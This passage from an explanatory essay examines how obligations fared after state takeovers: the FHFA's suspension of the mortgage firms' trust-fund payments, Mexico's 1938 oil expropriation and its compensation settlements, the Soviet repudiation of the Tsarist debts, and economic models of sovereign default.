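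Watt, a former Democratic congressman who had become director that January, ended the suspension on 11 December 2014, with the condition that the firms would not pay in any year when they had to draw on the Treasury. A new rule also barred them from passing the cost on to the lenders whose loans they bought. The firms began setting money aside in 2015. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Orders GSEs to Start Contributing to Trust Funds* (2014) put the first year's contribution at about $290 million.

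FHFA did not make the firms pay for the missed years. At $290 million a year, six years of payments would have come to about $1.7 billion. The true figure was probably higher, because the firms bought more loans in several of those years than in 2015. The funds recovered well, and FHFA's *Enterprise Affordable Housing Allocations* lists a release of more than $1.1 billion in February 2022. Watt only had to lift the suspension because the duty to pay was still in the statute, whereas reviving Northern Rock's covenant would have taken a new agreement or new legislation.

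### Questions to ask of any takeover

Northern Rock and the two mortgage firms failed in the same financial crisis, in countries with independent courts and stable governments. Both states took care to protect the firms' ordinary lenders but stopped the payments to public purposes, so even an orderly, lawful takeover does not guarantee that a beneficiary will keep being paid. Two rescues are too few to establish how often this happens. They also provide little evidence about the takeover of a highly profitable firm, such as a successful AI developer, where the state would have more income to share and more reason to keep it. A revolutionary government might not replace even part of the lost payments.

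For any particular takeover, it helps to ask:

1. Which entity made the promise? Find the exact company that signed and check whether it still exists. A parent company, a subsidiary and the state are all different debtors unless one of them has guaranteed another's promise.
2. Where does the income now arise? A share of one company's profit is worth little if the new owner moves the profitable business elsewhere. The definition of profit matters too. After the partly nationalized Lloyds bank took over a rival, a Scottish charity with a similar covenant claimed £3.5 million, counting a huge accounting gain from the deal as profit. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2013, and the charity got £38,920.
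3. Who may suspend payment, and on what grounds? Look for an end date, an outside review and a duty to make up missed payments. The power is especially risky if the person who holds it also runs the firm.
4. Who may sue, and can the state take that right away? The Northern Rock Foundation had signed a deed with the bank, but the Treasury could terminate the deed by order. A family waiting for an affordable flat had not signed anything, and would have had to persuade a court that the suspension had injured it in particular.

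## Valuing and settling a seizure: Mexican oil, 1938 to 1947

When a state takes property and admits that it should pay, the two sides still have to agree on how much, in what form and when. President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated Mexico's foreign oil companies in March 1938, and settling these points with all of them took nine years. At one stage the American companies were claiming about twenty times what Mexico thought their property was worth.

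Cárdenas won the presidency in a 1934 election under the constitution of 1917, and he came from the same political movement as the presidents before him. His government was settled, and it was taking back rights that its predecessors had confirmed.

### Who owned the oil underground

From 1884, Mexican law gave landowners ownership of the oil beneath their land, and foreign companies bought and leased land on that basis. Mexico claimed the subsoil for the nation in Article 27 of its 1917 constitution. The companies wanted to know whether this applied to land they already held.

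Mexican officials informally assured the United States in 1923, in talks on Bucareli Street in Mexico City, that companies would keep the oil on land they had begun to work before 1917. President Plutarco Elías Calles then approved a law limiting such rights to fifty years, but he dropped the limit after negotiating with the American ambassador, Dwight Morrow. The U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938* describes the resulting Calles–Morrow agreement of 1928 as reaffirming the companies' rights on land they had worked before 1917.

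Neither understanding was a treaty, and neither ruled out expropriation with compensation. Mexico could expropriate the companies and still keep its word, provided it paid for the oil and not just the wells.

### From a wage dispute to a decree

In November 1936 the oil workers' union demanded better pay and benefits worth $8.3 million a year, along with control over nearly all hiring. A strike followed in 1937, and Cárdenas appointed a commission to find out what the companies could afford. In *La lucha de Mexico por su petroleo*, Silva Herzog recalls leading the young economists who examined the companies' finances. In August the commission settled on $7.3 million.

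Maurer's *The Empire Struck Back* (2011) re-examines the whole dispute, and its seminar version gives both sides' figures for the oil companies' 1936 profits. The companies reported a total of $3.7 million. The government put the figure at $15.4 million and accused them of hiding profits by selling oil cheaply to their own affiliates. Nearly all the difference concerned Mexican Eagle, a company controlled by Royal Dutch-Shell that produced more than 60 per cent of Mexico's oil.

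By early 1938 the two sides were fairly close on money. The companies offered $6.5 million if they could keep control of staffing, but the federal labour board had awarded the workers $7.3 million and more say over personnel. The Supreme Court upheld the award at the beginning of March. On 15 March the companies said they could not comply, and the board suspended their labour contracts. Workers began seizing loading terminals and shutting pipelines. Cárdenas announced the expropriation on 18 March.

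Maurer thinks the American companies took this risk knowingly. Salt water was seeping into their old fields, and they had valuable assets elsewhere, particularly in Venezuela, where they did not want unions to expect similar concessions. The one promising new field, Poza Rica, belonged to Mexican Eagle.

Cárdenas promised compensation within ten years. That September he told Congress that the money would come from profits on oil sales, according to a press report headed *MEXICO FIRM*. A committee led by his wife, Amalia Solórzano, also collected cash and goods from ordinary Mexicans to help pay the companies, according to INEHRM, the government's historical institute.

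### The boycott and the silver

The companies organized a boycott of Mexican oil, and the British government joined it. Mexico's oil exports fell by half, and Nazi Germany became its main customer, according to the U.S. State Department.

The companies also tried to stop individual cargoes through foreign courts, but most states still had absolute immunity from suit. An American federal court dismissed a case over oil worth $1.7 million that Mexican Eagle claimed, and Belgian and Dutch courts took a similar view. In France, Mexican Eagle won at first, lost on appeal, and had to compensate distributors who had waited ten months for their oil.

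Britain asked for the properties back in April 1938. Hansard (1938) quotes a minister calling the seizure "inherently unjustified". Hansard also records that Mexico refused and challenged Britain's right to intervene, because Mexican Eagle was a Mexican corporation. This was a serious objection to a claim of diplomatic protection, because a company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. As the quarrel grew worse, Mexico broke off diplomatic relations.

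The United States could apply stronger pressure because its Treasury bought Mexican silver. Silver supplied 24 per cent of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, wanted to stop the purchases, but Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, feared that an economic crisis would drive Mexico towards the Axis powers or communism.

Accounts differ on whether Hull or the Treasury prevailed over silver purchases. Maurer writes that Hull persuaded Morgenthau to suspend the purchases and cut the price the Treasury supported from 45 to 43 cents an ounce. According to the U.S. State Department, the American ambassador had Mexico treat Hull's note on the subject as undelivered, and opposition from the Treasury eventually made Hull back down. Both accounts may be right, but about different months. In January 1939 a congressman introduced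 a bill to end silver purchases, so the Treasury had presumably resumed them by then. Hull made sure the bill did not pass, but it reminded Mexico that Congress could end the purchases.

### The Hull formula

Hull's name is now attached to a legal standard that he set out in a dispute over farms. By July 1938 American owners were claiming $10.1 million for land that Mexico had taken from them since 1927 without payment. On 21 July Hull complained that Mexico had not made "adequate, effective and prompt compensation", in a note printed as the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)* (1938). Lawyers call this the Hull formula, and usually put "prompt" first:

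- *Prompt* payment comes at once or very soon. Hull wrote that taking property without compensation was confiscation, even if the government intended to pay one day.
- *Adequate* payment covers the full value of the property.
- *Effective* payment is in a form the owner can use, which for a foreigner usually means a convertible currency.

He argued that if a government could pay whenever its finances allowed, it could take far more than it could ever pay for.

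Eduardo Hay, Mexico's foreign minister, replied on 3 August. Time magazine quoted him as saying that no principle of international law required immediate or even deferred payment for "expropriations of a general and impersonal character". He was referring to a land reform that took estates from Mexicans and foreigners alike. Mexico accepted that its own laws obliged it to pay, but insisted on deciding when and how. A poor country that had to pay foreign landowners at once might never be able to redistribute land, and would be treating them better than its own citizens.

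Hay's argument fitted land reform better than oil, because the oil decree named particular companies. Mexico repeatedly said it would pay them. In April 1940 the U.S. State Department answered that an expropriation was lawful only if the compensation met Hull's standard, and proposed binding arbitration over the amount and means of payment. Mexico declined, wanting its own courts to determine the amount first.

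Hull was more flexible in practice. In November 1938 he had settled the terms for the farm claims, and Mexico then paid about $1 million a year. At that rate, even the $10.1 million would have taken about a decade to pay off.

### Settling with the American companies

Sinclair Oil broke with the other companies and made its own deal in 1940. It received $8.5 million, according to Time, and the right to buy Mexican crude at a discount. Maurer gives the discount as 25 cents a barrel on 20 million barrels, which would have been worth another $5 million.

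These were good terms for Sinclair. Mexican officials had estimated its 1936 profits at only $0.6 million, compared with $1.9 million for Mexican Petroleum, the subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey. Mexico probably thought it worth paying extra to split the companies. After the settlement, the other companies could no longer easily claim that Mexico would never pay.

War in Europe then further weakened the remaining companies' bargaining position. They had relied on support from Washington, which now wanted a friendly neighbour more than high compensation for Standard Oil. But Mexico's position was weaker too, because the British blockade had cut it off from its German and Italian customers and it needed American credit.

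The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Division of the American Republics* proposed a bargain covering much more than oil. Mexico would deposit $9 million for the oil properties, and each government would appoint an engineer to value them. Mexico would also pay $36 million for farm and other claims. In return, the United States would help stabilize the peso, buy Mexican silver and lend money for a highway. The two governments concluded an agreement along these lines in November 1941, less than three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

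In April 1942 the engineers, Morris Cooke and Manuel Zevada, valued the properties at $23,995,991, of which $18,391,641 was for Standard. "Lousy is the only word for it," one oilman told Time, but the companies had no realistic way to get a better offer.

The State Department's historians give the settlement as roughly $29 million, apparently the same award with interest. Interest had brought the total to $29,137,700.84 by September 1947, according to Time. Maurer lists payments of $9 million in 1942, $3.8 million in 1943 and about $4.1 million in each of the next four years, which add up to about the same amount.

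### The British settlement

Britain had less to offer Mexico, and it could not easily compromise. After it stopped buying Mexican oil, it relied more on Venezuela and Iran, and British officials feared that a deal with Mexico would lead those two countries to demand better terms. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, complained in 1941 that this gave Venezuela and Iran a veto over British policy.

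The war eventually helped Britain by making it an important American ally. Mexico began seeking $150 million in new American credits in 1946, and Maurer reports that the US government quietly agreed to withhold new loans until Mexico settled with Britain.

That February, Britain and Mexico agreed to appoint experts, much as the United States had done. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom and the Government* (1946) instructed the experts to ignore technical considerations and value the properties "on a basis of justice and equity". Mexico would pay in US dollars, with interest. Neither government could use the agreement as a precedent in a later dispute.

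The UK Parliament's treaty records date the final agreement to 29 August 1947. According to Maurer, Mexico agreed to pay $81.5 million plus interest from 1938. The Spectator (1947) reported fifteen annual instalments of $8,689,257, a total of about $130 million.

The British therefore got dollars, as the Hull formula required, but did not receive the last instalment until September 1962. That December, the United Nations General Assembly passed its resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. By then, newly independent countries were increasingly expropriating foreign firms. The resolution recognizes a state's right to nationalize for reasons such as public utility or the national interest, and requires it to pay "appropriate compensation" under both its own rules and international law.

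Both sides could accept the word "appropriate" because it left their disagreement open. The United States maintained that it meant prompt, adequate and effective compensation. Countries closer to Mexico's position could point to the reference to national rules and take a state's means into account. The General Assembly resolution is not a treaty, but lawyers have often cited it as evidence of customary international law because it had such wide support.

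### How much depended on the subsoil

When Cooke and Zevada reported, Time wrote that their award was almost three times Mexico's valuation and about an eighth of the companies'.

| Valuation of the American properties | Approximate amount | Oil underground |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $8 million to $9 million | Excluded |
| Cooke and Zevada | $24 million | Apparently excluded |
| The companies | $190 million | Included |

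Mexico's and the engineers' valuations of apparently the same assets, chiefly wells, pipelines and refineries, differed by about $15 million. The companies wanted nearly $170 million more than the award. If the engineers valued the equipment correctly, oil underground made up about seven-eighths of the companies' claim. That share is probably an upper limit, because the companies had reason to overstate the value of their equipment too.

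In *The Reply to Mexico*, Standard Oil objected to Mexico's position that it owed nothing for oil still underground. Mexico held that this oil had belonged to the nation since 1917 and that the companies had only a right to extract it. Standard could reply that the right itself was valuable and that Mexico had confirmed it in 1928.

Standard got little help on this point from its own government. In 1938 Time reported that Washington would accept compensation based on what the owners had spent buying and developing the properties, less depreciation. Under that method, a company that had paid very little for oil-rich land would recover very little.

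### Whether the companies lost

Most people at the time thought Mexico had won, and many historians have agreed. Maurer quotes Lorenzo Meyer, a leading historian of the dispute, who wrote that Mexican Eagle received only a third of the value of its property and that the settlement finally put Article 27 into effect.

Maurer instead compares the compensation with what investors had been willing to pay for the companies. This avoids the legal argument about the subsoil, since a buyer's price includes whatever the buyer expects to earn from the oil. In 1932 Standard paid cash and shares worth about $87 million for a group of companies, of which Mexican Petroleum made up roughly a fifth. Maurer puts the cost of the Mexican business at $17.5 million. Converting this to 1938 dollars and adding the shares Standard bought later brings it to $19.2 million. He values Standard's compensation at $19.4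 million, after discounting the payments to 1938 at 3.2 per cent a year.

On this evidence, the companies' $190 million claim looks greatly inflated. If Standard's share of the claim matched its share of the award, it wanted about $146 million for a business that had cost it $19 million.

However, 1932 was near the bottom of the Depression, when Standard could buy cheaply. The price may also have been low because investors already feared that Mexico would take the oil. Maurer answers that the business paid no dividends afterwards and usually lost money, and that its fields kept declining.

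Maurer's claim that Standard was fully compensated also depends on how he treats inflation. He describes his total as adjusted for inflation, but discounting the recorded payments at 3.2 per cent, without adjusting for inflation, gives a similar figure of about $25 million for all the companies that shared the award. American prices rose by more than half between 1938 and 1947, so in real terms Standard may well have recovered less than it paid.

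Maurer finds a much larger surplus for Mexican Eagle. The stock market valued the company at $12.2 million in 1936, and he estimates that its compensation was worth $43.6 million in 1938, after allowing for interest and inflation. But the Mexican government had estimated the company's 1936 profit at $11.9 million, nearly as much as its market value. If that estimate was right, Shell was probably taking much of the profit elsewhere, the share price understated what Mexico had seized, and the settlement was worth less than four years' profit. If the company's reported profit of $3.9 million was right, the settlement was generous, but the commission had overestimated what Mexican Eagle could afford to pay its workers.

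Mexico won control of the industry. The U.S. State Department tried to use loans to get foreign companies readmitted and gave up in 1950. But the early financial gains were small. Maurer finds that in the first eight years, government revenue from oil, excluding excise taxes, exceeded its earlier level only in 1941. Oil workers' real pay in 1944 was about the same as in 1937. The industry began to bring in more only after American loans helped Mexico expand production at Poza Rica, formerly Mexican Eagle's field.

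## Negotiating after a repudiation: the Tsarist debts, 1918 to 1997

Unlike Mexico, which always accepted that it owed the oil companies something, Soviet Russia denied that it owed the Tsar's creditors anything. Russian revolutionaries had warned these creditors twelve years earlier. In December 1905 the St Petersburg workers' council signed a manifesto against the Tsar's borrowing, which said that the people would not repay loans the government had taken out while openly at war with them. A few months later, investors, many of them in France, still bought a large new issue of Russian bonds. Toussaint (2017), in *Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success*, traces the later repudiation to the commitment made in the manifesto.

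### The decree and the sums owed

The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917. The Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) cancelled the loans of all earlier Russian governments, and their guarantees of other borrowers' loans, with effect from December 1917. It annulled foreign loans "without exception" but gave some Russians relief. Citizens of small means could exchange up to 10,000 rubles of old bonds for a new Soviet loan, savings-bank deposits were protected, and co-operatives and towns could apply for compensation.

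Histories give several dates for the decree, partly because Russia moved its calendar forward 13 days that winter. The Bolshevik cabinet adopted a first version on 14 January 1918, according to the editors' note to the American telegram *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State*. The head of the Central Executive Committee signed the final text on 3 February, according to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans of tsar's and Provisional*. The newspaper *Pravda* apparently printed it on 8 February, and the official gazette published it on 10 February, which is the best date to cite.

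Official Soviet figures put the state's debts at 60 billion rubles, of which 16 billion was foreign. The state owed Britain 7.5 billion and France 5.5 billion. *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (Denza and Poulsen, 2023) gives the total as £3.3 trillion, but the figure must be in billions, since 60 billion rubles was only about £6 billion even at the pre-war exchange rate.

Most of the British claim was for the British government's war loans to Russia, worth £500 million to £600 million. The Soviets had also confiscated about £200 million worth of British property, and 38,000 private claimants registered with the Foreign Office. France had 1.6 million claims, worth more than 11 billion francs, of which the Russian state owed 9 billion. The French government had encouraged small savers to buy the bonds because it wanted Russia as an ally against Germany. It therefore faced many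 more angry bondholders than Britain did, and it took a harder line for most of the next few years.

### What investors in Paris were betting on

*Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck, 2004) uses daily Paris prices from 1918 and 1919 for a 50-year, 5 per cent Russian bond issued in 1906. The price averaged 56.1 per cent of face value and never fell below 45 per cent. If investors had fully believed the decree, Russian bonds should have become almost worthless.

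The sharpest immediate fall in the bond's price came before the decree was official. In mid-January 1918, rumours of the decree pushed the price from 56 to 50.75 within days. The price had recovered to about 55 by the time *Pravda* published the text, and it fell less than 3 per cent over the following week. In October 1919, after twenty months of repudiation, the bond stood at 62.5.

Oosterlinck picked out the days with unusually large price changes and looked for news that might explain them. Investors seem to have had several possible payers in mind:

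- *A different Russian government.* The White armies, which were fighting the Bolsheviks in the civil war, generally promised to honour the debt. The price rose about 8 per cent in three days when General Anton Denikin's troops reached Orel, 320 kilometres from Moscow.
- *France.* It paid some of the interest in early 1918, and later let holders use unpaid interest coupons to buy a new French war loan. In the 1860s it had reimbursed about half of what its citizens invested in the Emperor Maximilian's Mexican bonds.
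- *The new states on Russia's borders.* In September 1918 a short-lived Ukrainian government promised payments on some of the bonds, and the price jumped 5 per cent. But the Allies began their final offensive against Germany on the same day.
- *Germany.* The Treaty of Versailles left room for a future Russian government to claim reparations, which it could have used to pay its creditors.
- *The Bolsheviks themselves.* Their early hints of repayment seem to have raised the price. By November 1919, when the foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, offered to pay, it did not move that day.

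Economists call this a *peso problem*, in which a price reflects an event that investors reasonably thought possible but that never happened. The general explanation is persuasive, because buyers who expected only a repeat of the Mexican bailout should have paid no more than about 50. They must have seen some chance of a better result.

The links between price changes and particular events are much less certain. The price rose 10 per cent in the week after the Bolsheviks shot the Tsar, and it fell 5 per cent on the day the Whites captured Perm. Some of the largest changes match no known event. Hardly anyone traded for months at a time, so a holder with many bonds to sell might not have got the quoted price. Oosterlinck also did not compare the bond with a French one, which would have shown how far news from the Western Front was moving the whole market.

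A high bond price after a repudiation is therefore weak evidence of what the new rulers intend. In Paris, the price mostly reflected the chance that the Bolsheviks would lose power or that somebody else would pay.

### What each side claimed

In March 1918 Britain and France declared that no authority in Russia could repudiate the Tsar's obligations, because "a nation is responsible for the acts of its government". This was the usual continuity rule, which the declaration extended to any new states that might come to represent Russia.

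In 1921 Chicherin answered that "no people is bound to pay for the chains it had borne". He nevertheless offered to recognize some pre-war debts if the Allies would co-operate economically. He presented this as a concession, not an obligation.

The Soviet government also wanted the empire's property abroad. Britain had received about £60 million of imperial gold during the war, and later got £8 million of the gold that the Bolsheviks had paid Germany under their 1918 peace treaty. Several London banks held Russian state accounts. Under the ordinary rule, a government that inherits a state's assets also inherits its debts, so claiming the property while repudiating the debts looked inconsistent.

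The best defence of this position is probably that the assets belonged to the Russian people, who had neither agreed to the debts nor gained from them. Sack later developed a similar argument about odious debts. But Denza and Poulsen find that Soviet negotiators never set out this defence in detail, and showed little interest in whether particular loans had paid for repression or railways. They conclude that the Soviets used the idea as a bargaining tool.

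### The counterclaim for intervention

The Soviets had a better argument in their demand for damages. Britain had sent some 40,000 troops to support the Whites, and France, Japan, Greece and the United States had also intervened. The Allies said at first that they were trying to keep Russia in the war against Germany, but they stayed after Germany surrendered in November 1918.

In 1922 Soviet negotiators reminded Britain that it had once paid the United States $15.5 million for letting a Confederate warship, the *Alabama*, sail from an English port. They argued that the Allies owed Russia far more for an invasion and a blockade than Britain had owed for one ship. Denza and Poulsen think the comparison was poor, because Britain had formally declared itself neutral in the American Civil War but not in the Russian one. But customary law already restricted intervention in other countries' civil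 wars, though less precisely.

The British government publicly rejected the counterclaim but had private concerns about it. In May 1924 Sir Cecil Hurst, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, wrote that Britain could defend its actions up to Germany's defeat as self-protection, but would struggle to justify its later actions before an independent tribunal. He warned against admitting this because the admission would also hurt Britain's allies.

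In January 1972 the Soviet government valued its claim for the first time, at 20.5 billion gold rubles (£2.05 billion). Eileen Denza, then a junior Foreign Office lawyer and later co-author of the 2023 article, looked for a defence to it. She found that no government Britain still recognized had invited the troops, that there was no sizeable British community in Russia to protect, and that the fighting had continued well after the war with Germany ended. She concluded that the major operations had no legal justification. The article is partly an account of her own work, since she also negotiated the eventual settlement, but Hurst had reached much the same view of the later operations almost fifty years earlier.

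Even if the intervention was illegal, the Soviet figure may have been far too high. The Treasury argued in the 1920s that the Whites would have fought without British help, and Russians on both sides did much of the damage. No tribunal ever examined the sum, but even a third of it would have offset Britain's war loans to Russia, excluding interest.

Britain could not fairly ignore its own liability. Yet private claimants had played no part in the invasion, and their government was preparing to give up most of their claims in return for the Soviets dropping their own claims against Britain. One claimant, a Mr Stewart, complained that private individuals had to pay for damage British forces had done.

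### Trade, recognition and failed treaties

By 1920 unemployment in Britain was high, and David Lloyd George, the prime minister, wanted Russian orders for British factories. The Soviet government needed machinery, medicine and an end to the blockade. In March 1921 the two governments signed a trade agreement that left the old debts for a later treaty. It also froze the Russian accounts at Barings, a London bank. The Soviets promised not to claim this money, which became known as the Baring balances, and Britain promised not to use it to pay claimants.

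The agreement brought *de facto* recognition, meaning that Britain provisionally accepted the Soviet government as the one in control. This immediately made trade safer for importers and weakened the position of people whose property had been taken. In *Luther v. Sagor*, an English court upheld a Soviet decree that had seized a timber factory, so a former owner could no longer expect to recover goods from such a factory when the goods reached Britain.

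The Allies met Soviet representatives at Genoa in April 1922. In one letter the Soviet delegation argued that Russia's economic condition justified releasing it from its debts. In another it denied owing them, on the grounds that governments born of revolution need not respect their predecessors' obligations. Maxim Litvinov, Chicherin's deputy, said that the Allies were claiming 65 billion gold francs and that Russia was claiming 125 billion.

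Lloyd George proposed a compromise. The Allies would write off part of the war loans, Russia would acknowledge its pre-war debts and compensate former owners, and payments would not start for ten years. He expected an acknowledgement to satisfy British business even if no money followed. The Soviets refused, offering former owners only preference for new concessions. France also objected, because it thought haggling over the debts undermined the principle of paying them. A further meeting at The Hague achieved nothing.

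Private negotiation came closer to a settlement. Leslie Urquhart's mining company had a claim of £56 million, about a quarter of the British total, and later that year he nearly agreed terms with Soviet officials. Lenin suspected a British plot to set a precedent for compensation and made sure the deal was not ratified.

In 1924 Britain's first Labour government granted the Soviet Union full, or *de jure*, recognition without getting a settlement in return. In August it signed two treaties under which the Soviets would negotiate with private claimants and, once those talks had made progress, receive a loan backed by the British government. Four days before the general election that October, a newspaper published the Zinoviev letter, probably a forgery, which appeared to show Moscow encouraging sedition in Britain. The Conservatives won, refused to ratify the treaties and later broke off relations.

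Labour restored relations in 1929 and set up a joint committee on the claims. Soviet negotiators now demanded proof of every claim, knowing that few claimants had kept their papers. In March 1939 a British minister proposed in Moscow that each side cancel its claims and that Britain distribute the Baring balances to its own citizens. Litvinov broadly agreed but would not add any Soviet money, and war broke out before the two governments could settle the point.

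Full recognition had also entitled the Soviet government to Russian state property in Britain, including the Baring balances, but it never went to court for them. The Foreign Office later guessed that the Soviet government feared that claiming the assets would look like accepting the debts. British ministers considered seizing the balances several times in the 1930s but held back, mainly because a seizure might have frightened other governments that kept money in London.

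### The Baltic gold

In 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and British owners lost property there too. The three countries' central banks had deposited gold at the Bank of England, and Britain refused to hand it to the Soviets. In retaliation the Soviets stopped paying Lena Goldfields, a British company that had agreed in 1935 to accept £3 million for a lost mining concession.

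Britain came to accept the annexation de facto but never de jure. Full recognition would have given the Soviets a strong claim to the gold, and even negotiating over the gold might have seemed to imply recognition. Government lawyers spent years looking for a way round this. In 1949 they drafted a bill to seize the gold for British claimants, but the Soviets still owed about £40 million for equipment Britain had supplied since 1941 and might have stopped paying. Ministers shelved the bill and avoided telling most claimants why.

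By the 1960s that danger was passing, and another Labour government wanted better relations with Moscow. In a 1968 agreement, the Soviets let Britain keep the gold and use it for compensation. Claimants recovered about 43 per cent of their assessed losses. A fifth of the gold went to investors in Lena Goldfields and another Russian mining company, whose losses were unrelated to the Baltic states. Britain also gave the Soviets £500,000 to spend on British shoes, clothes and other goods.

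The Foreign Office called the result a "0–0 draw", although the owners of the gold had taken no part in the negotiations. When the Baltic states regained their independence in 1991, they asked for the gold back. Foreign Office lawyers accepted that Britain owed them compensation, and John Major's government restored the gold in 1992. British taxpayers therefore paid for losses that the Soviet Union had caused.

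### The British settlement of 1986

Britain suggested a mutual waiver of the Tsarist claims in 1976, on much the same lines as in 1939. The Soviets showed some interest but then asked for a detailed examination of each side's claims instead. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the talks remained suspended.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet government sought more foreign loans because its oil revenue was falling, and it wanted to sell bonds in London. The Bank of England and the Treasury refused to allow sterling bonds until the Soviets had settled the old debts. In August 1984, the Soviets proposed new talks. Denza and Poulsen regard the refusal as the leverage Britain had lacked for sixty years. The British embassy in Moscow was more doubtful at the time, because Western banks were already lending to the Soviets. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and his good relations with Margaret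 Thatcher must also have helped.

The agreement of July 1986 had four main articles and fewer than 600 words. Each side dropped its claims, so neither had to admit that the other's were valid. Britain kept the frozen Russian accounts, apart from £2.65 million that it paid to the Soviet Union. British officials justified this payment as the contents of old diplomatic accounts, but they did not know what those accounts contained. Denza chose the figure, which a Bank of England official said had "a certain spurious authenticity".

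Some 3,677 claimants shared £62.4 million, or 55 per cent of the face value of their bonds and property. Prices had risen roughly thirteenfold since 1920, so the payments were worth only about 4 per cent of face value in real terms. Nobody received interest, and many other holders had died or could not prove their claims. Denza and Poulsen estimate that British investors recovered about 2 per cent of what Russia had owed them, and the French journal Revue Banque puts the figure at 1.6 per cent.

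China settled its smaller pre-revolutionary debts to British holders the following year, and could then issue sterling bonds too. China has therefore made at least one exception to its refusal to pay such debts, when a creditor's government controlled access to a market China wanted to use.

### The French agreements

France had more claimants and no comparable pool of frozen money, so Russia had to supply the money itself. In a memorandum of 26 November 1996, it promised $400 million, in eight half-yearly payments, to settle all claims from before 9 May 1945. Russia was returning to the international bond market that month. A second agreement followed on 27 May 1997.

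The two governments left it unclear what the money was for, and both could probably accept the ambiguity. According to one official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the sum was not a net figure, because France recognized none of Russia's claims. According to another Assemblée record, it was the balance of the two countries' mutual claims.

A census found 315,219 bondholders. Even if all the money had gone to them and none to people who had lost other property, they would have received less than $1,300 each on average. Toussaint calculates that the total payment was about 1 per cent of what France had claimed. The French government told its parliament that full repayment had been impossible, and it no longer supports its citizens' claims.

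| Settlement | For the claimants | Source of the money | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic claims, 1968 | About £6.5 million | Baltic states' gold | 43 per cent of assessed losses |
| British Tsarist claims, 1986 | £62.4 million | Frozen Russian accounts in Britain | 55 per cent of face value, or about 2 per cent in real terms |
| French Tsarist claims, 1996–97 | $400 million | Russian government | About 1 per cent |

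### Why it took so long

The continuity rule supported the creditors as clearly in 1918 as in 1986, but they recovered almost nothing in the years between. Neither the British nor the Soviet government wanted a court to apply the rule, because the Soviets would probably have lost on the debts and Britain might have lost on its intervention in the Russian Civil War.

Law had more influence on the assets. Whether recognition was de facto or de jure determined who could claim the Baltic gold, and fear of setting a precedent kept the Baring balances intact until Britain could distribute them. Creditors with no frozen assets to draw on mostly did worse. German and Belgian holders never got a settlement from Russia, although Germany had briefly secured payments in 1918 as part of its peace treaty.

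Recognition was a strong bargaining tool that Britain could use only once. The Soviets had wanted it badly enough in 1921 to discuss the debts. After granting it in 1924, Britain could threaten to withdraw its ambassador, but it had little to offer except trade, which British manufacturers wanted as much as the Soviets did. France, Italy and other countries recognized the Soviet government at around the same time, partly because they feared competitors would take the Russian market. They might have obtained more by jointly withholding recognition, but each country had a reason to grant it.

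The delay also cost the creditors money. In 1939, Britain held out for an extra Soviet payment instead of accepting the settlement available. It accepted a similar one in 1986, after most of the original bondholders had died.

### What repudiation cost in credit

Denza and Poulsen write that the Soviet economy remained largely shut off from international capital markets for many years. Toussaint, who campaigns for countries to repudiate unjust debts, argues that the repudiation did the Soviets little harm. He points out that German banks agreed to lend to them in 1926, the city of Vienna in 1927 and Norway in 1929. He also quotes Sack, who was hostile to the Soviets but wrote in 1938 that they could get commercial credit "practically for the asking".

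These accounts mostly concern different kinds of borrowing. The loans on Toussaint's list were largely trade credits, which lenders gave so that the Soviets would buy their country's goods. Such credit usually falls due within a few years and cannot be spent freely. The Tsar had sold hundreds of thousands of savers bonds that ran for decades, and the Soviet government had no similar source of money between the wars. Toussaint also cites the export bank that the United States set up in 1934 to finance trade with the Soviet Union, but the bank made no Soviet loans in the 1930s because the two governments could not agree on the old debts.

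It is harder to say how much of this exclusion the repudiation caused. Lenders also had to consider that the Soviets had confiscated private property, were openly hostile to capitalism and ran a country ruined by war. In the 1930s the international bond market collapsed, and governments that had never repudiated a debt could not borrow either. Even if the Soviet government had acknowledged the debts in 1918, it might have found few buyers for its bonds.

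If the Soviet government had recognized the Tsarist debts, it would also have had to pay them. At 5 per cent, interest on 16 billion rubles of foreign debt would have come to 800 million rubles a year, more than half the value of everything the Russian Empire exported in 1913. In the 1920s Russia's share of world trade was less than a third of what it had been before the war.

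## Calculating when a new government gains by paying

The Soviet government had to weigh the cost of paying the Tsar's debts against the credit it might gain. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since about 1980. They usually assume that no court can make a government pay, and work out what it would lose by refusing. They disagree about what that loss is, which matters when judging whether a government will keep a particular promise. A government that needs loans may pay to keep getting them, but one that doesn't need to borrow must have another reason to pay.

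### The threat of losing credit

A country whose income rises and falls with harvests or oil prices can borrow in bad years and repay in good ones, so that its people consume about the same amount every year. A poor country can also borrow to build things that earn more than the interest. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) describes both motives. In Eaton and Gersovitz's best-known model, lenders never again lend to a government that has defaulted, so the government repays as long as future loans are worth more to it than the money it owes.

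This limits how much a government can borrow. The more it owes, the more it gains by defaulting, but it loses the same future credit however large the debt is. Past some amount it would default, and lenders who understand this stop lending before then. To tell how close the limit is, each lender has to know the country's total debt, not only its own loan. Eaton and Gersovitz conclude that the threat of repudiation can severely restrict lending even if governments rarely carry it out.

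In the version that later became standard, set out in Tomz and Wright's 2013 review, a country that defaults loses part of its output and cannot borrow for a time. Each year it has some chance of returning to the market with its old debts forgiven. Simulations of this model rarely produce debts above 10 per cent of national income, but the foreign debts of 72 poorer countries' governments peaked at around 40 per cent in 1987. Lenders had probably lent too much by then, since it was the height of a debt crisis, but the gap still suggests that the simple model leaves out some reasons to pay or to lend. Versions with long-term loans, or with partial repayment after a default, come closer to the real figures.

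### Saving instead of borrowing

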